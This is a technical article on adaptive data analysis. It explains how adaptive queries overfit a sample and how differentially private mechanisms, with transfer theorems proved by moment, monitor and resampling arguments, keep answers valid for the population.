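# Differentially private answers to adaptive queries: Laplace noise and private multiplicative weights as defences against overfitting

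## How adaptive questions overfit a dataset

Adaptive data analysis means choosing what to ask of a dataset based on earlier answers from it. An analyst plots a variable, notices a pattern, drops some records, fits a model to the rest and tests the coefficients that look promising. Most empirical work is adaptive, as is most machine learning, where developers score a model on a test set, adjust it and score it again. Standard statistical guarantees, such as p-values and confidence intervals, hold only if the analyst chose the analysis before looking at the data. When the question depends on the sample, the answer may overfit, reflecting accidents of the sample more than facts about the population. Since 2014 computer scientists have designed algorithms that answer the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the data, so that the answers stay valid however the analyst picks the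 questions. Several of these algorithms come from differential privacy, a theory first developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset.

The statistician David Freedman gave the classic demonstration of the problem in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors, and fitted a linear regression. He then kept only the predictors that showed some sign of significance and fitted a second regression to those, on the same rows. The second regression appeared significant, although all the data were random. Freedman ran ten simulations. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, ran 1,000, keeping every predictor with a p-value below 0.25. The average p-value of the whole regression fell from 0.50 before the screening to 0.011 after it. About a quarter of the noise predictors, twelve or thirteen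 of the 50, pass such a cut-off by chance, and the second test does not account for the predictors that were discarded. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, say the danger arises when the number of data points is close to the number of variables.

Freedman's result gained wider significance in the debate about why so many published findings fail to replicate. One cause is cherry-picking, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. Statisticians have good corrections for this if they know which tests were run. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler problem, which they named the garden of forking paths. A researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led to a different test. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, observes that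 the number of analyses that might have happened can grow exponentially with the number of choices along the way, and treats Freedman's paradox as an example of the same problem.

Most statistical remedies for adaptivity covered a specific pair of steps, such as selecting variables and then fitting a regression. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues sought a guarantee for any sequence of steps. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman had shown in 2014 that such guarantees have hard limits. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Bassily, Nissim and colleagues soon improved the positive results.

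### The game between analyst and mechanism

All of this work uses the same model. Let X be the set of possible data points and P an unknown distribution over X that represents the population. A sample S = (x₁, …, xₙ) consists of n independent draws from P. An algorithm called the mechanism holds the sample. The analyst, who may be a person or a program, never sees the sample and can only send queries to the mechanism. In round j the analyst chooses a query q_j, which may depend in any way on the earlier queries and answers, and the mechanism returns a number a_j. The interaction ends after k rounds, and the full record of queries and answers is called the transcript.

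The queries are statistical queries, which are functions q that assign a value between 0 and 1 to every possible data point. The empirical answer, q(S), is the average of q over the sample S. The population answer, q(P), is its average over the distribution P, and is the one the analyst wants. A mechanism has population accuracy (α, β) for k queries if, with probability at least 1 − β, all k answers lie within α of the corresponding population answers. Sample accuracy is the same condition with empirical answers as the target. The requirement must hold for every possible analyst. In the version of Bassily and colleagues, the analyst also chooses P, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows the population and tries to make the answers inaccurate.

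Statistical queries cover many common analyses. The share of a population with some disease is a statistical query, and so is average age once the analyst rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The analyst can compute variance from two statistical queries, the mean and the mean of the squares, although variance itself is not the mean of any fixed function. The analyst can find a median by asking what share of the population lies below a threshold and moving the threshold after each answer, which already makes the sequence of queries adaptive. Many optimisation methods need only the average gradient of a loss function, and each coordinate of that gradient is a mean.

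Classifier accuracy is the most important example in machine learning. Suppose each data point is a pair (x, y) of features and a label, and f is a rule that predicts the label from the features. The query q(x, y) is 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. The population answer is then the true accuracy of f, and the empirical answer is its accuracy on the sample. A machine learning competition with a public leaderboard is an instance of the game. Each submission is a query, and the organiser's scoring program is the mechanism, which returns empirical answers.

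### Why questions fixed in advance are cheap

Returning the empirical answer is the obvious thing to do, and for queries that the analyst fixes before anyone draws the sample it works very well. For such a query the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean q(P). Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a large error:

Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2·exp(−2α²n).

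With k queries, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is 2k·exp(−2α²n). This is at most β as soon as

n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

The sample size needed for fixed queries grows only with the logarithm of their number. About 2,600 samples suffice to answer 10,000 fixed queries to within 0.05, with 95% confidence in all the answers at once, and about 3,500 suffice for a million.

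Both steps fail when a query depends on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent values with mean q(P), but if earlier answers helped shape q, the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) are no longer independent and their mean can differ from q(P). The union bound covered only k queries, but an adaptive analyst may choose a different next query for each possible answer, so there are more than k possible queries to cover.

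A union bound still works for adaptive queries if it covers every query the analyst might ask. If the analyst uses no randomness and every query takes only the values 0 and 1, each empirical answer is one of n + 1 fractions, so the possible sequences of queries and answers form a tree with n + 1 branches at each step. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses such a tree in designing a leaderboard. The tree contains at most about (n + 1)^k queries, all fixed before the sample exists, so a union bound over the whole tree is valid. But the logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k·ln(n + 1), so the required sample size becomes roughly k·ln(n)/(2α²), which grows with k rather than with ln(k).

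Even this fails if queries can take arbitrary values between 0 and 1 and receive exact answers, because two queries are then enough to overfit badly. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes a first query whose answer encodes the entire sample in its low-order digits. Such a query can be built by numbering the possible data points 1, 2, 3 and so on, and giving point i the value (n + 1)^(−i). When the answer is multiplied by n and written in base n + 1, the i-th digit is the number of times point i occurs in the sample. The second query takes the value 1 on the points in the sample and 0 everywhere else. Its empirical answer is 1, but its population answer is practically 0 if the population is spread over many possible points. *Lecture 11* (Nikolov and Lucas, 2018) gives a similar case with n¹⁰⁰ equally likely points, where the population answer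 is about 1/n⁹⁹.

Nobody asks questions like that by accident, and rounding the answers to a few digits would stop this kind of overfitting. But a more ordinary strategy shows that the brute-force bound is not far too pessimistic, even for reasonable analysts.

### The majority-vote attack

Take a dataset in which each row has k features and one label, each worth +1 or −1, and let a fair coin decide every entry. No feature has anything to do with the label, so every classifier that predicts the label from the features has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The analyst does not know this, and proceeds sensibly:

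1. For each feature, ask how often it agrees with the label.
2. If the answer is below one half, flip the feature, so that it now agrees more often than not.
3. Build a classifier that predicts by majority vote among the k features, flipped where necessary, and ask for its accuracy.

The mechanism returns empirical answers throughout. To calculate its answer in the last step, let A_ij = +1 if feature j agrees with the label in row i, and −1 if it does not. These values are independent fair coin flips. For one feature, the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements is A_1j + … + A_nj. This sum is a random walk of n steps, and its average distance from zero is about √(2n/π), or 0.8·√n. Flipping makes the sum positive for every feature. The average surplus per row is then about 0.8/√n, so a flipped feature agrees with the label in any given row of the sample with probability about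 1/2 + 0.4/√n. At n = 10,000 this probability is about 50.4%, which is too close to 50% to notice.

Now fix a row and count across the features instead. The vote there has a margin, the number of features that vote correctly minus the number that vote wrongly. Its mean is k times the surplus, 0.8·k/√n. Its standard deviation is very nearly √k, since the k votes are independent of one another and each is close to a fair coin. For large k the margin roughly follows a normal distribution, and the vote is right when the margin is positive. The probability of that is

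Φ( (0.8·k/√n) / √k ) = Φ( 0.8·√(k/n) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The same holds for every row, so this is also the accuracy that the mechanism reports. With n = k = 10,000 the margin has mean 80 and standard deviation 100, and the reported accuracy is Φ(0.8), about 79%. On fresh data the same classifier scores 50%.

For a sample of 10,000 rows, the formula compares with Hoeffding's guarantee for fixed queries as follows.

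| Features (k) | Reported accuracy of the vote (truth: 50%) | Error bound for k fixed queries, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 2.5 points |
| 40,000 | 94.5% | 2.7 points |

The first k queries in the attack are fixed in advance, and their answers are accurate. With 10,000 features, all 10,000 answers lie within 2.5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Only the last query depends on earlier answers, and its answer is off by 29 points. One round of adaptivity is enough to produce this error because the analyst uses the first answers to construct a query in which thousands of tiny errors add up in the same direction.

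When k is small compared with n, the excess over 50% is close to √(k/n)/π. Keeping it below α therefore takes at least k/(π²α²) samples. For 10,000 features and an error of 0.05, that is about 400,000 samples, compared with the 2,600 that were enough for fixed queries. The linear dependence on k in the brute-force bound is therefore necessary, and only the logarithmic factor may be unnecessary.

Other versions of the attack behave the same way. In *Lecture 24*, Smith and Ullman (2025) weight random classifiers by how far each one's score lies from one half, and report an overestimate of about 0.10 for n = 1,000 and k = 100. The formula above gives 60% accuracy for the same values. In the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst fits a linear model to d columns of normally distributed noise by taking the sign of each column's mean. The model's apparent correlation averages √(2/π)·√(d/n),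 the same expression as inside Φ, although the true correlation is zero. Smith notes that an analyst who drops the weak features instead of flipping them, much as Freedman did, also overfits at the rate √(k/n).

Rounding the answers does not prevent this kind of overfitting. Blum and Hardt prove that a vote of this kind still gains an advantage of order √(k/n) when every answer has an error of up to 1/√n. They simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. Their analyst submitted random guesses, kept those that scored above one half and took a majority vote, without looking at any data. The leaderboard score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Kaggle, which runs many such competitions, rounded its scores to about five decimal places, which is far too fine to matter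 because 1/√4000 is about 0.016. Stronger attacks exist, and some work against mechanisms much more sophisticated than rounding. The damage done by reusing real test sets has to be measured, and an analyst who is not trying to overfit may do far less harm than the formula allows.

### Sample splitting

The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for each new question. If new data are too expensive, the mechanism can divide the sample at random into k parts of n/k points and answer each query from a part of its own. This is sample splitting. No earlier answer carries any information about the part that serves the current query, so the query is as good as fixed in advance and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Each part must be large enough for the union bound over k queries, which gives a total of

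n ≥ k·ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

For the 10,000 queries above, at an error of 0.05, sample splitting needs about 26 million samples. The required sample size grows at least in proportion to k, as it does for plain empirical answers, but sample splitting comes with a proof that the answers are valid. It also requires k to be known at the start, and research groups that share a dataset must all agree on the partition and keep to it.

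An analyst who knows which questions depend on earlier answers can do much better. In the majority-vote attack, two parts would be enough, one for the k questions about single features and one for the final vote. With 5,000 rows in the second part, the vote's reported accuracy would almost always fall within 1.5 percentage points of 50%. Splitting data into a training set and a holdout set uses the same idea, and it works for the first round of questions put to the holdout. After that, the analyst has seen answers from the holdout too, so the next model may depend on them.

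### Differential privacy

In the majority-vote attack, the final classifier is right on 79% of the rows in the sample and 50% of all others. Anyone who has the classifier can therefore guess better than chance whether a given row was in the sample. With many more features than rows, the guess is almost certain to be right, because the vote's margin on a row from the sample is then many standard deviations above zero. This gap in accuracy is both the overfitting and the leak of information about individual rows, which suggests that a mechanism built to prevent such leaks might also prevent overfitting.

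Differential privacy makes "preventing such leaks" exact. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single data point, and for every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities are over M's random choices only. If one data point changes, the new probability of any set of outputs is at most e^ε times the old one, plus δ. For ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so someone who sees the output learns very little about whether a particular point was in the data. The value of δ must be far smaller than 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen row in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n but is not private.

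Plain empirical answers are not differentially private for any useful ε and δ, because changing one data point can change an answer, and the probability of the old answer then drops from 1 to 0. A private mechanism therefore has to randomise. When a mechanism interacts with an analyst, it is private if, for every analyst, the algorithm that runs the whole interaction and outputs the transcript satisfies the differential privacy inequality. Bassily and colleagues call the same condition max-KL stability, partly because it is useful even for data that are not about people.

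Older notions of stability in learning theory also limit how far one data point can affect a result, but they can fail once an analyst starts to build on the results. Differential privacy has two properties that make it suitable for adaptive questions. The first is adaptive composition. If an analyst runs several differentially private algorithms on the same data, choosing each in the light of the earlier outputs, the combination is still private, with an ε and a δ no larger than the sums of the separate ones. A finer theorem does better when each ε is small. For k algorithms that are each (ε, δ)-private, and any δ′ > 0, the combination is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private with

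ε′ = √(2k·ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

The amounts that successive answers reveal about any one data point partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so the total over k answers grows roughly with √k. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives a total of 10, which offers hardly any protection because it allows one data point to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. The advanced composition theorem, with δ′ set to one in a million, gives a total of 0.54. This theorem is why some mechanisms need only about √k samples to answer k adaptive queries.

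The second property is closure under post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is private with the same ε and δ. For a deterministic function f, this holds because f(M(S)) lands in a set O exactly when M(S) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into O, and the definition already covers that set. A randomized function is an average over deterministic ones, so the guarantee holds for it too. The analyst's next query is a function of the transcript so far, so it is also the output of a differentially private algorithm, even if the analyst is malicious or knows the population perfectly. The analyst can therefore produce the second query of the two-query example, which singles out the points of the sample, only with small probability. The transfer theorem uses this restriction on the queries to derive accuracy on the population.

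## Why private answers also hold for the population

A mechanism can compare its answers with the sample but not with the population. The transfer theorem guarantees that a differentially private, sample-accurate mechanism also gives answers close to the population answers, for every analyst and every population. Dwork and colleagues proved the first version of the theorem, and two later proofs greatly improved it.

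An answer a to a query q can miss the population answer because it differs from the empirical answer, or because the empirical answer itself differs from the population answer:

|a − q(P)| ≤ |a − q(S)| + |q(S) − q(P)|.

The mechanism controls the first term because it can compute q(S). The second term is the overfitting, which depends on how the analyst chose q.

### Why the analyst may be arbitrary

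The theorem holds for any analyst because, by the post-processing property, any query the analyst computes from private answers is itself private. Dwork and colleagues could therefore treat the analyst and the mechanism as a single private algorithm that takes the sample and outputs a query. The question is then whether such an algorithm can output a query whose mean on the sample is far from its mean on the population.

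The same reasoning applies to queries the analyst never sends. A researcher who forms a hypothesis after reading the transcript has computed it from private answers, so the hypothesis is unlikely to fit the sample much better than the population. One of the proofs below applies this to an imaginary observer who knows P exactly.

### The bound in expectation

The simplest version of the result concerns averages, and its proof works by swapping a single data point. Bassily and colleagues credit this version to Frank McSherry, one of the four people who first defined differential privacy, and date it to 2008 or earlier.

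Let W be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that takes a sample S and outputs a statistical query q. Let x′ be one more point drawn from P, independently of S. For a given position i, let S′ be S with xᵢ replaced by x′.

1. S and S′ differ in one point. For any threshold z, the probability that q(xᵢ) exceeds z is therefore at most e^ε times as large when q = W(S) as when q = W(S′), plus δ.
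2. The expected value of a number between 0 and 1 is the integral of these probabilities over z from 0 to 1. The expected value of q(xᵢ) under q = W(S) is therefore at most e^ε times its expected value under q = W(S′), plus δ.
3. The point xᵢ is not in S′ and is independent of it. For the query W(S′), xᵢ is simply a fresh draw from P, so the expected value of q(xᵢ) equals that of q(P).

Averaging over all positions i gives E[q(S)] ≤ e^ε·E[q(P)] + δ. Since q(P) is at most 1, the sample average can exceed the population average by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The same steps work in the other direction, so

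|E[q(S)] − E[q(P)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

The bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, is 0.0202 for ε = 0.02 and a negligible δ. It limits the majority-vote attack, which with 10,000 rows and 10,000 features produces a classifier whose accuracy is on average 0.288 higher on the sample than on the population. An (ε, δ)-private interaction can lead to such a classifier only if the bound is at least 0.288, which requires an ε of at least 0.25 when δ is negligible.

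A bound on the average gap does not guarantee that each answer is accurate. A query that overfits upwards in half of all runs and downwards by the same amount in the other half has an average gap of zero. Even if the average size of the gap were at most 0.02, Markov's inequality would only show that the probability β of a gap above 0.05 is at most 40%. To bring β down to 0.1%, the average size would have to be at most 0.00005. Dwork and colleagues point out that the required sample size then grows polynomially with 1/β, whereas under a good bound it depends only on the logarithm of 1/β. This difference matters when the analyst asks thousands of queries and wants all the answers to be right.

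### Moments

The first high-probability proof, by Dwork and colleagues, applies the swap to many points at once. Take δ = 0, and let r be a whole number. The power q(S)^r is the average, over all lists of r positions in the sample, of the product of the r values of q at those positions. Swapping the r points on a list for fresh ones changes at most r data points, so privacy costs a factor of at most exp(rε). For any fixed function f that the algorithm might output, and a fresh sample T, this gives

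E[ q(S)^r | q = f ] ≤ exp(rε) · E[ f(T)^r ].

The right-hand side involves a fixed function and fresh data, so standard results apply to it. High powers help because they magnify large gaps. If q(S) exceeds q(P) by α, then q(S)^r exceeds q(P)^r by a factor of at least (1 + α)^r. With ε = α/2, privacy allows a factor of only exp(rα/2), which is far smaller when r is large, so such gaps must be rare. If ε ≤ α/2 and n ≥ 12·ln(4/β)/α², the gap |q(S) − q(P)| exceeds α with probability at most β. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the proof uses a power of about 660, and the condition on n requires about 40,000 samples.

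The argument has to change when δ is positive, because the algorithm may output any particular function f with a minute probability, and conditioning on that event divides δ by this probability. Dwork and colleagues condition instead on q(P) lying in an interval of width α, and ignore intervals that q(P) rarely falls into. Even then, δ has to be as small as exp(−4·ln(8/β)/α), which is about 10⁻³¹² for α = 0.05 and β = 0.001. Such a small δ weakens the privacy guarantee from the advanced composition theorem, which contains the factor √ln(1/δ′). This factor is about seven times larger here than at δ′ = 10⁻⁶. This argument also covers only one query at a time, so k queries require β/k in place of β.

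The same paper has a second proof for δ = 0, which covers more than means. Suppose the private algorithm outputs an object y of any kind, and let R(y) be the set of samples that would be misleading for y. If the sample is misleading for each fixed y with probability at most β, and ε ≤ √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), then it is misleading for the y that the algorithm chooses with probability at most 3√β. For example, y could be a hypothesis test, with R(y) the samples on which the test rejects a true null hypothesis. For n = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, an ε of 0.026 is small enough, and the chance of a false rejection is at most 0.003 even though the analyst chose the test after seeing answers from the same data. The proof uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much more likely a sample becomes once y is known. The logarithm of this ratio changes by at most ε when one data point changes, and McDiarmid's inequality,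 which is related to Hoeffding's, shows that it is rarely large.

### The monitor

Bassily and colleagues removed both the tiny δ and the dependence on k with a thought experiment. It begins by supposing that a private, sample-accurate mechanism fails, meaning that with probability greater than β, at least one of its answers has a population error above α.

1. Draw N ≈ 1/β independent samples and run the mechanism and the analyst separately on each. With probability at least one half, some run contains an answer with an error above α.
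2. Let an imaginary program called the monitor read all N transcripts. The monitor knows P, so it can find the worst of the kN answers. It outputs the query behind that answer, together with the number of the run. Where necessary it reverses the sign of the query, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.
3. Changing one data point affects only one of the runs, and the monitor's choice is post-processing. The monitor is therefore private with the same ε and δ as the mechanism.
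4. The swap argument, extended to N samples, shows that the average gap between the sample and the population for the monitor's query is at most e^ε − 1 + Nδ.
5. By assumption, the average population error of the monitor's query is at least α/2. The mechanism is accurate on each sample, so most of this error must be a gap between the sample and the population. If ε and δ are small enough, step 4 rules out so large a gap.

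The mechanism therefore fails with probability at most β. For statistical queries, the theorem guarantees that a mechanism is (α, β)-accurate on the population if it is private with ε = α/64 and δ = αβ/32 and is (α/8, αβ/16)-accurate on the sample. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the required δ is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³¹². The conditions no longer depend on the number of queries, because the monitor can pick the worst of any number of queries without losing privacy.

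Step 4 works because, under differential privacy, using N samples multiplies δ by N but does not change ε, and δ can be made smaller with little loss of accuracy. The proof's weakness is its constants. A mechanism has to be eight times as accurate on the sample as the analyst needs it to be on the population, and the factor of 64 in ε is even worse.

### Drawing the sample again after the answers

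Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, gave a proof that needs no monitor and has much better constants. It starts from the transcript t of the finished interaction. An observer who knows P, the mechanism and the analyst's strategy, but has not seen the sample, can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible sample is given t. These probabilities form the posterior distribution over samples. Let m_j be the posterior mean of query q_j, the average of q_j(S′) over samples S′ from the posterior. The proof uses m_j to connect the answer a_j to the population answer q_j(P), but nobody has to compute it in practice.

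If we discard the sample S after the last answer and draw a new sample S′ from the posterior given the transcript t, the pair (S′, t) has the same distribution as (S, t). This again follows from Bayes' rule. Drawing a sample and then a transcript gives each pair probability Pr[S]·Pr[t | S], which equals Pr[t]·Pr[S | t], the probability of drawing the transcript first and then the sample. Any property of the sample and transcript therefore holds with the same probability for the redrawn sample as for the real one.

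**Sample accuracy ties the answers to their posterior means.** Let the mechanism have sample accuracy (α, β), and let its answers lie between 0 and 1. (Moving an answer from outside this range to the nearest end never makes it less accurate.) Call a transcript bad if some answer a_j is further than α + c from m_j, for a small number c > 0. Say that the answer is too high. Then a_j − q_j(S′) − α has an average above c over the redrawn samples. Since this quantity is never more than 1, it must be positive with a probability greater than c. So after a bad transcript, the redrawn sample contradicts the answer by more than α with a probability greater than c. Over all transcripts, however, such contradictions have a probability of at most β, just as they do for the real sample. Bad transcripts therefore have a probability of at most β/c:

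Pr[ max_j |a_j − m_j| > α + c ] ≤ β/c.

This step does not use privacy, and it holds even for a mechanism that returns exact empirical answers. In the majority-vote attack, the transcript ends with a reported accuracy of 79%. The classifier has 79% accuracy on every sample that could have produced this transcript, so the posterior mean is also 79%. Both are 29 points above the classifier's population accuracy of 50%.

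**Privacy keeps the posterior means close to the population answers.** Jung and colleagues call an interaction (ε′, δ′)-posterior sensitive if, for every P, the probability that some posterior mean m_j is ε′ or more away from q_j(P) is at most δ′. Small values of ε′ and δ′ are good because they mean the transcript barely changes the expected value of any query.

For δ = 0 the proof takes a few lines. Pick a random point from the sample and ask how likely it is to be x, before and after the transcript is known. By Bayes' rule,

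Pr[point is x | t] / Pr[point is x] = Pr[t | point is x] / Pr[t] ≤ e^ε.

The inequality follows from differential privacy, because fixing one data point changes the probability of any transcript by a factor of at most e^ε. So the posterior weight of each x is at most e^ε times its weight under P, and the same argument shows that it is at least e^(−ε) times that weight. Averaging q_j with these posterior weights gives a mean between e^(−ε)·q_j(P) and e^ε·q_j(P), so the posterior mean differs from q_j(P) by at most e^ε − 1. This holds for every transcript.

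If δ is positive, individual transcripts can break the bound, because privacy gives little protection against outcomes with a probability below δ. The proof therefore treats such transcripts as a group. Let B be the set of transcripts in which the posterior mean of some query exceeds its population answer by more than g, and suppose that Pr[B] > δ/(2d) for some d > 0. For each transcript in B, the proof marks the data points that have become more likely than they were under P. It then compares how often the transcript is in B and a chosen point is one of its marked points in two experiments. The linked experiment draws a sample, runs the interaction and picks a random point from that sample. The unlinked experiment runs the interaction in the same way but draws the point separately from P.

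- The event is more likely in the linked experiment, by more than g·Pr[B]. A query has values of at most 1, so its mean can rise by g only if the marked points together gain at least g in weight.
- Privacy limits the difference to (e^ε − 1)·Pr[B] + δ. By the assumption about B, this is less than (e^ε − 1 + 2d)·Pr[B].

The two statements contradict each other if g is at least e^ε − 1 + 2d. With g = e^ε − 1 + 2d, B therefore has probability at most δ/(2d). Posterior means that are too low add at most the same probability, so the interaction is (e^ε − 1 + 2d, δ/d)-posterior sensitive. Post-processing preserves privacy, so the result also holds for any query computed from the transcript, even one the mechanism never answered.

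### The transfer theorem

Adding the two distances gives the theorem of Jung and colleagues. Suppose that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and has sample accuracy (α, β) for statistical queries. Then for every analyst, every distribution P and all c, d > 0,

Pr[ max_j |a_j − q_j(P)| > α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d ] ≤ β/c + δ/d.

The numbers c and d play no part in the mechanism. They only determine how the analysis trades a larger error for a smaller failure probability. For example, let α = 0.05, ε = 0.02, β = δ = 10⁻⁶ and c = d = 10⁻³. The error bound is

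0.05 + 0.0202 + 0.001 + 0.002 ≈ 0.073,

and the failure probability is at most 10⁻³ + 10⁻³ = 0.002. With c = d = 10⁻² the failure probability drops to 0.0002, but the error bound rises to about 0.10.

Dividing β and δ by small numbers weakens the result less than Markov's inequality weakened the bound in expectation, because β can be made very small with only a modest increase in the error. With normally distributed noise, an error that occurs once in a million times is only about one and a half times as large as one that occurs once in a thousand. The sample size n does not appear in the theorem, but it matters because a mechanism needs enough data to achieve both a small α and a small ε.

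The following table compares what the three proofs require of a mechanism to guarantee a population error of at most 0.073 with a failure probability of at most 0.002. For the moment argument, the table reserves half of the error and half of the failure probability for the sample.

| Proof | ε | δ | Error allowed on the sample | Failure probability allowed on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments, Dwork and colleagues (one query only) | 0.009 | 10⁻⁴²⁷ | 0.037 | 0.001 |
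| Monitor, Bassily and colleagues | 0.0011 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Resampling, Jung and colleagues | 0.02 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ |

The monitor argument allows less than a fifth of the sample error and about an eighteenth of the ε that the resampling argument allows. The constants in the published monitor proof were not meant to be the best possible, but Jung and colleagues report that their resampling bound also beats a numerically optimised version of the monitor bound by a wide margin.

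For δ = 0, Jung and colleagues avoid the division by c by showing that the empirical answers on redrawn samples cluster tightly around the population answer. They obtain an error of α + (e^ε − 1) + √(2·ln(2/η)/n) with a failure probability of β + η, for any η > 0. For n = 100,000 and η = 0.001, the square root is about 0.012. The only extension to positive δ that they know of divides δ by a factor of n and gives a worse result than their main theorem.

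Bassily and colleagues extended the theorem from means to any function of the whole sample that changes by at most 1/n when one data point changes, such as the variance of a variable between 0 and 1 or the error rate of the best decision tree of a given size. The population answer is then the function's average over fresh samples of size n. In Jung and colleagues' version, the only change is that 4d replaces 2d. Both groups also handle requests for the parameter θ that minimises some loss. They define a new query as the loss of the mechanism's chosen θ minus the smallest loss that any θ achieves on the same sample, and treat the mechanism as having answered it with 0. If 0 is accurate on the sample and the process is private, then θ is also nearly optimal for the population.

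### Why both conditions are needed

Exact empirical answers have zero sample error, but they are not private, and the majority-vote attack produces an error of 29 points with them. A mechanism that answers 1/2 to every query is private with ε = δ = 0. Its transcript reveals nothing about the sample, so every posterior mean equals the population answer. But its answers can be wrong by as much as 1/2 on both the sample and the population, and an analyst learns nothing from them. Useful mechanisms lie between these extremes. More noise lowers ε but raises the sample error α, and the theorem's bound on population error grows with their sum.

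When the constant mechanism has a large error on the population, it also has a large error on the sample. Suppose the true share of some group is 0.9 and the mechanism answers 0.5. The empirical answer will be close to 0.9, so comparing the two answers reveals the error. Bassily and colleagues prove that, in general, a private mechanism's population error is close to its sample error, whether that error is small or large. In their words, "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it". Exact empirical answers lack this property, since the final answer in the majority-vote attack is wrong for the population but has no error on the sample.

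The formal statement behind this remark concerns only the query that a private algorithm outputs, not any answers. Let an (ε, δ)-private algorithm output a statistical query q, with ε below 1/3, δ below ε/4 and n at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε². Then the gap |q(S) − q(P)| reaches 18ε with probability less than δ/ε. The proof needs a different monitor, because without accurate answers a monitor can't identify the query that overfits its sample from the transcripts alone. The new monitor has to use the samples, and it stays private by choosing a query at random with probabilities that favour large gaps. Similarly, a real mechanism may compare its answer with the empirical one, but it has to add noise to the comparison, because announcing the exact difference would reveal the exact empirical answer.

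### In what sense the theorem is optimal

Bassily and colleagues show with an example that the failure probability of δ/ε cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. An algorithm divides the sample into 1/α blocks of αn points and publishes each block in full with probability δ, independently of the others. Each data point affects only one block, so the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. Let q be 1 on all published points and 0 elsewhere. Its population answer is 0, because a finite set of points has probability 0 under P. But if the algorithm publishes at least one block, which happens with probability at least δ/(2α), the empirical answer is at least α. For n = 10,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, there are 20 blocks of 500 points, and the chance of overfitting by at least 0.05 is about 2 in 100,000.

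The example shows only that the step from privacy to the population is optimal. It leaves open whether another kind of mechanism could answer more queries from the same data. Bassily and colleagues note that private mechanisms have little room for improvement, because known lower bounds already limit their accuracy on the sample. A substantially better result would have to rest on a weaker form of stability or a different idea.

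### Weaker forms of stability

Differential privacy is a stronger condition than the transfer theorem requires. It must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that P would almost never produce, and it must protect every data point. Researchers have tried to relax both requirements.

The most direct relaxation drops the factor e^ε. An algorithm is ε-TV (total variation) stable if changing one data point changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most ε. Post-processing preserves this property. Bassily and colleagues show that if a mechanism is TV stable with ε = α/4 and its largest error on the sample is at most α/2 on average, then its largest population error is at most α on average. High-probability guarantees are much harder to get, because applying the monitor to N samples now multiplies ε itself by N. Composition is also worse, since ε for k answers grows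 with k instead of √k. A related notion based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how distributions differ, restores the √k, but its failure probabilities still shrink only polynomially.

In *Typical Stability*, Bassily and Freund (2016) compare two whole samples drawn independently from the same source, rather than two neighbouring datasets. They require that, with probability at least 1 − ν, the mechanism's output distributions on the two samples agree up to a factor of e^η and an additive τ. The output may then reveal what typical samples have in common, which is information about the population, but hardly anything about which typical sample was used. For η below 1 and ν below 1/10, any event that involves both the sample and the output has a probability of at most e^η times its probability if the output came from an independent sample, plus τ + 5ν. Overfitting is such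 an event, so if the sample value of a query fixed in advance differs from its expected value by more than α with probability at most ν, the sample value of a query chosen using the mechanism's output does so with probability at most (e^η + 5)·ν + τ.

This argument requires only that queries fixed in advance are reliable, not that the data points are independent or that each has a limited effect on a query. Typical stability therefore applies to correlated data such as the nodes of a graph, where sample splitting can fail, and to averages of variables with no upper limit. However, the guarantee holds only for the family of distributions it was designed for. Composition also requires care, because each answer changes the distribution of the data given what the analyst knows. A sample that was typical at the start may not be typical later, so the failure probabilities of the separate answers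 can't simply be added.

Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, asked how far one can weaken stability before the transfer theorem fails. Their notion, local statistical stability, uses the same posterior as the resampling proof. It compares the distribution of a random point from the sample before and after a transcript is known. The transcript's stability loss is the total probability gained by the points that became more likely. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-locally statistically stable if, for every set of transcripts, the probability of the set times the amount by which its average loss exceeds ε is at most δ, so transcripts with a large loss must be rare.

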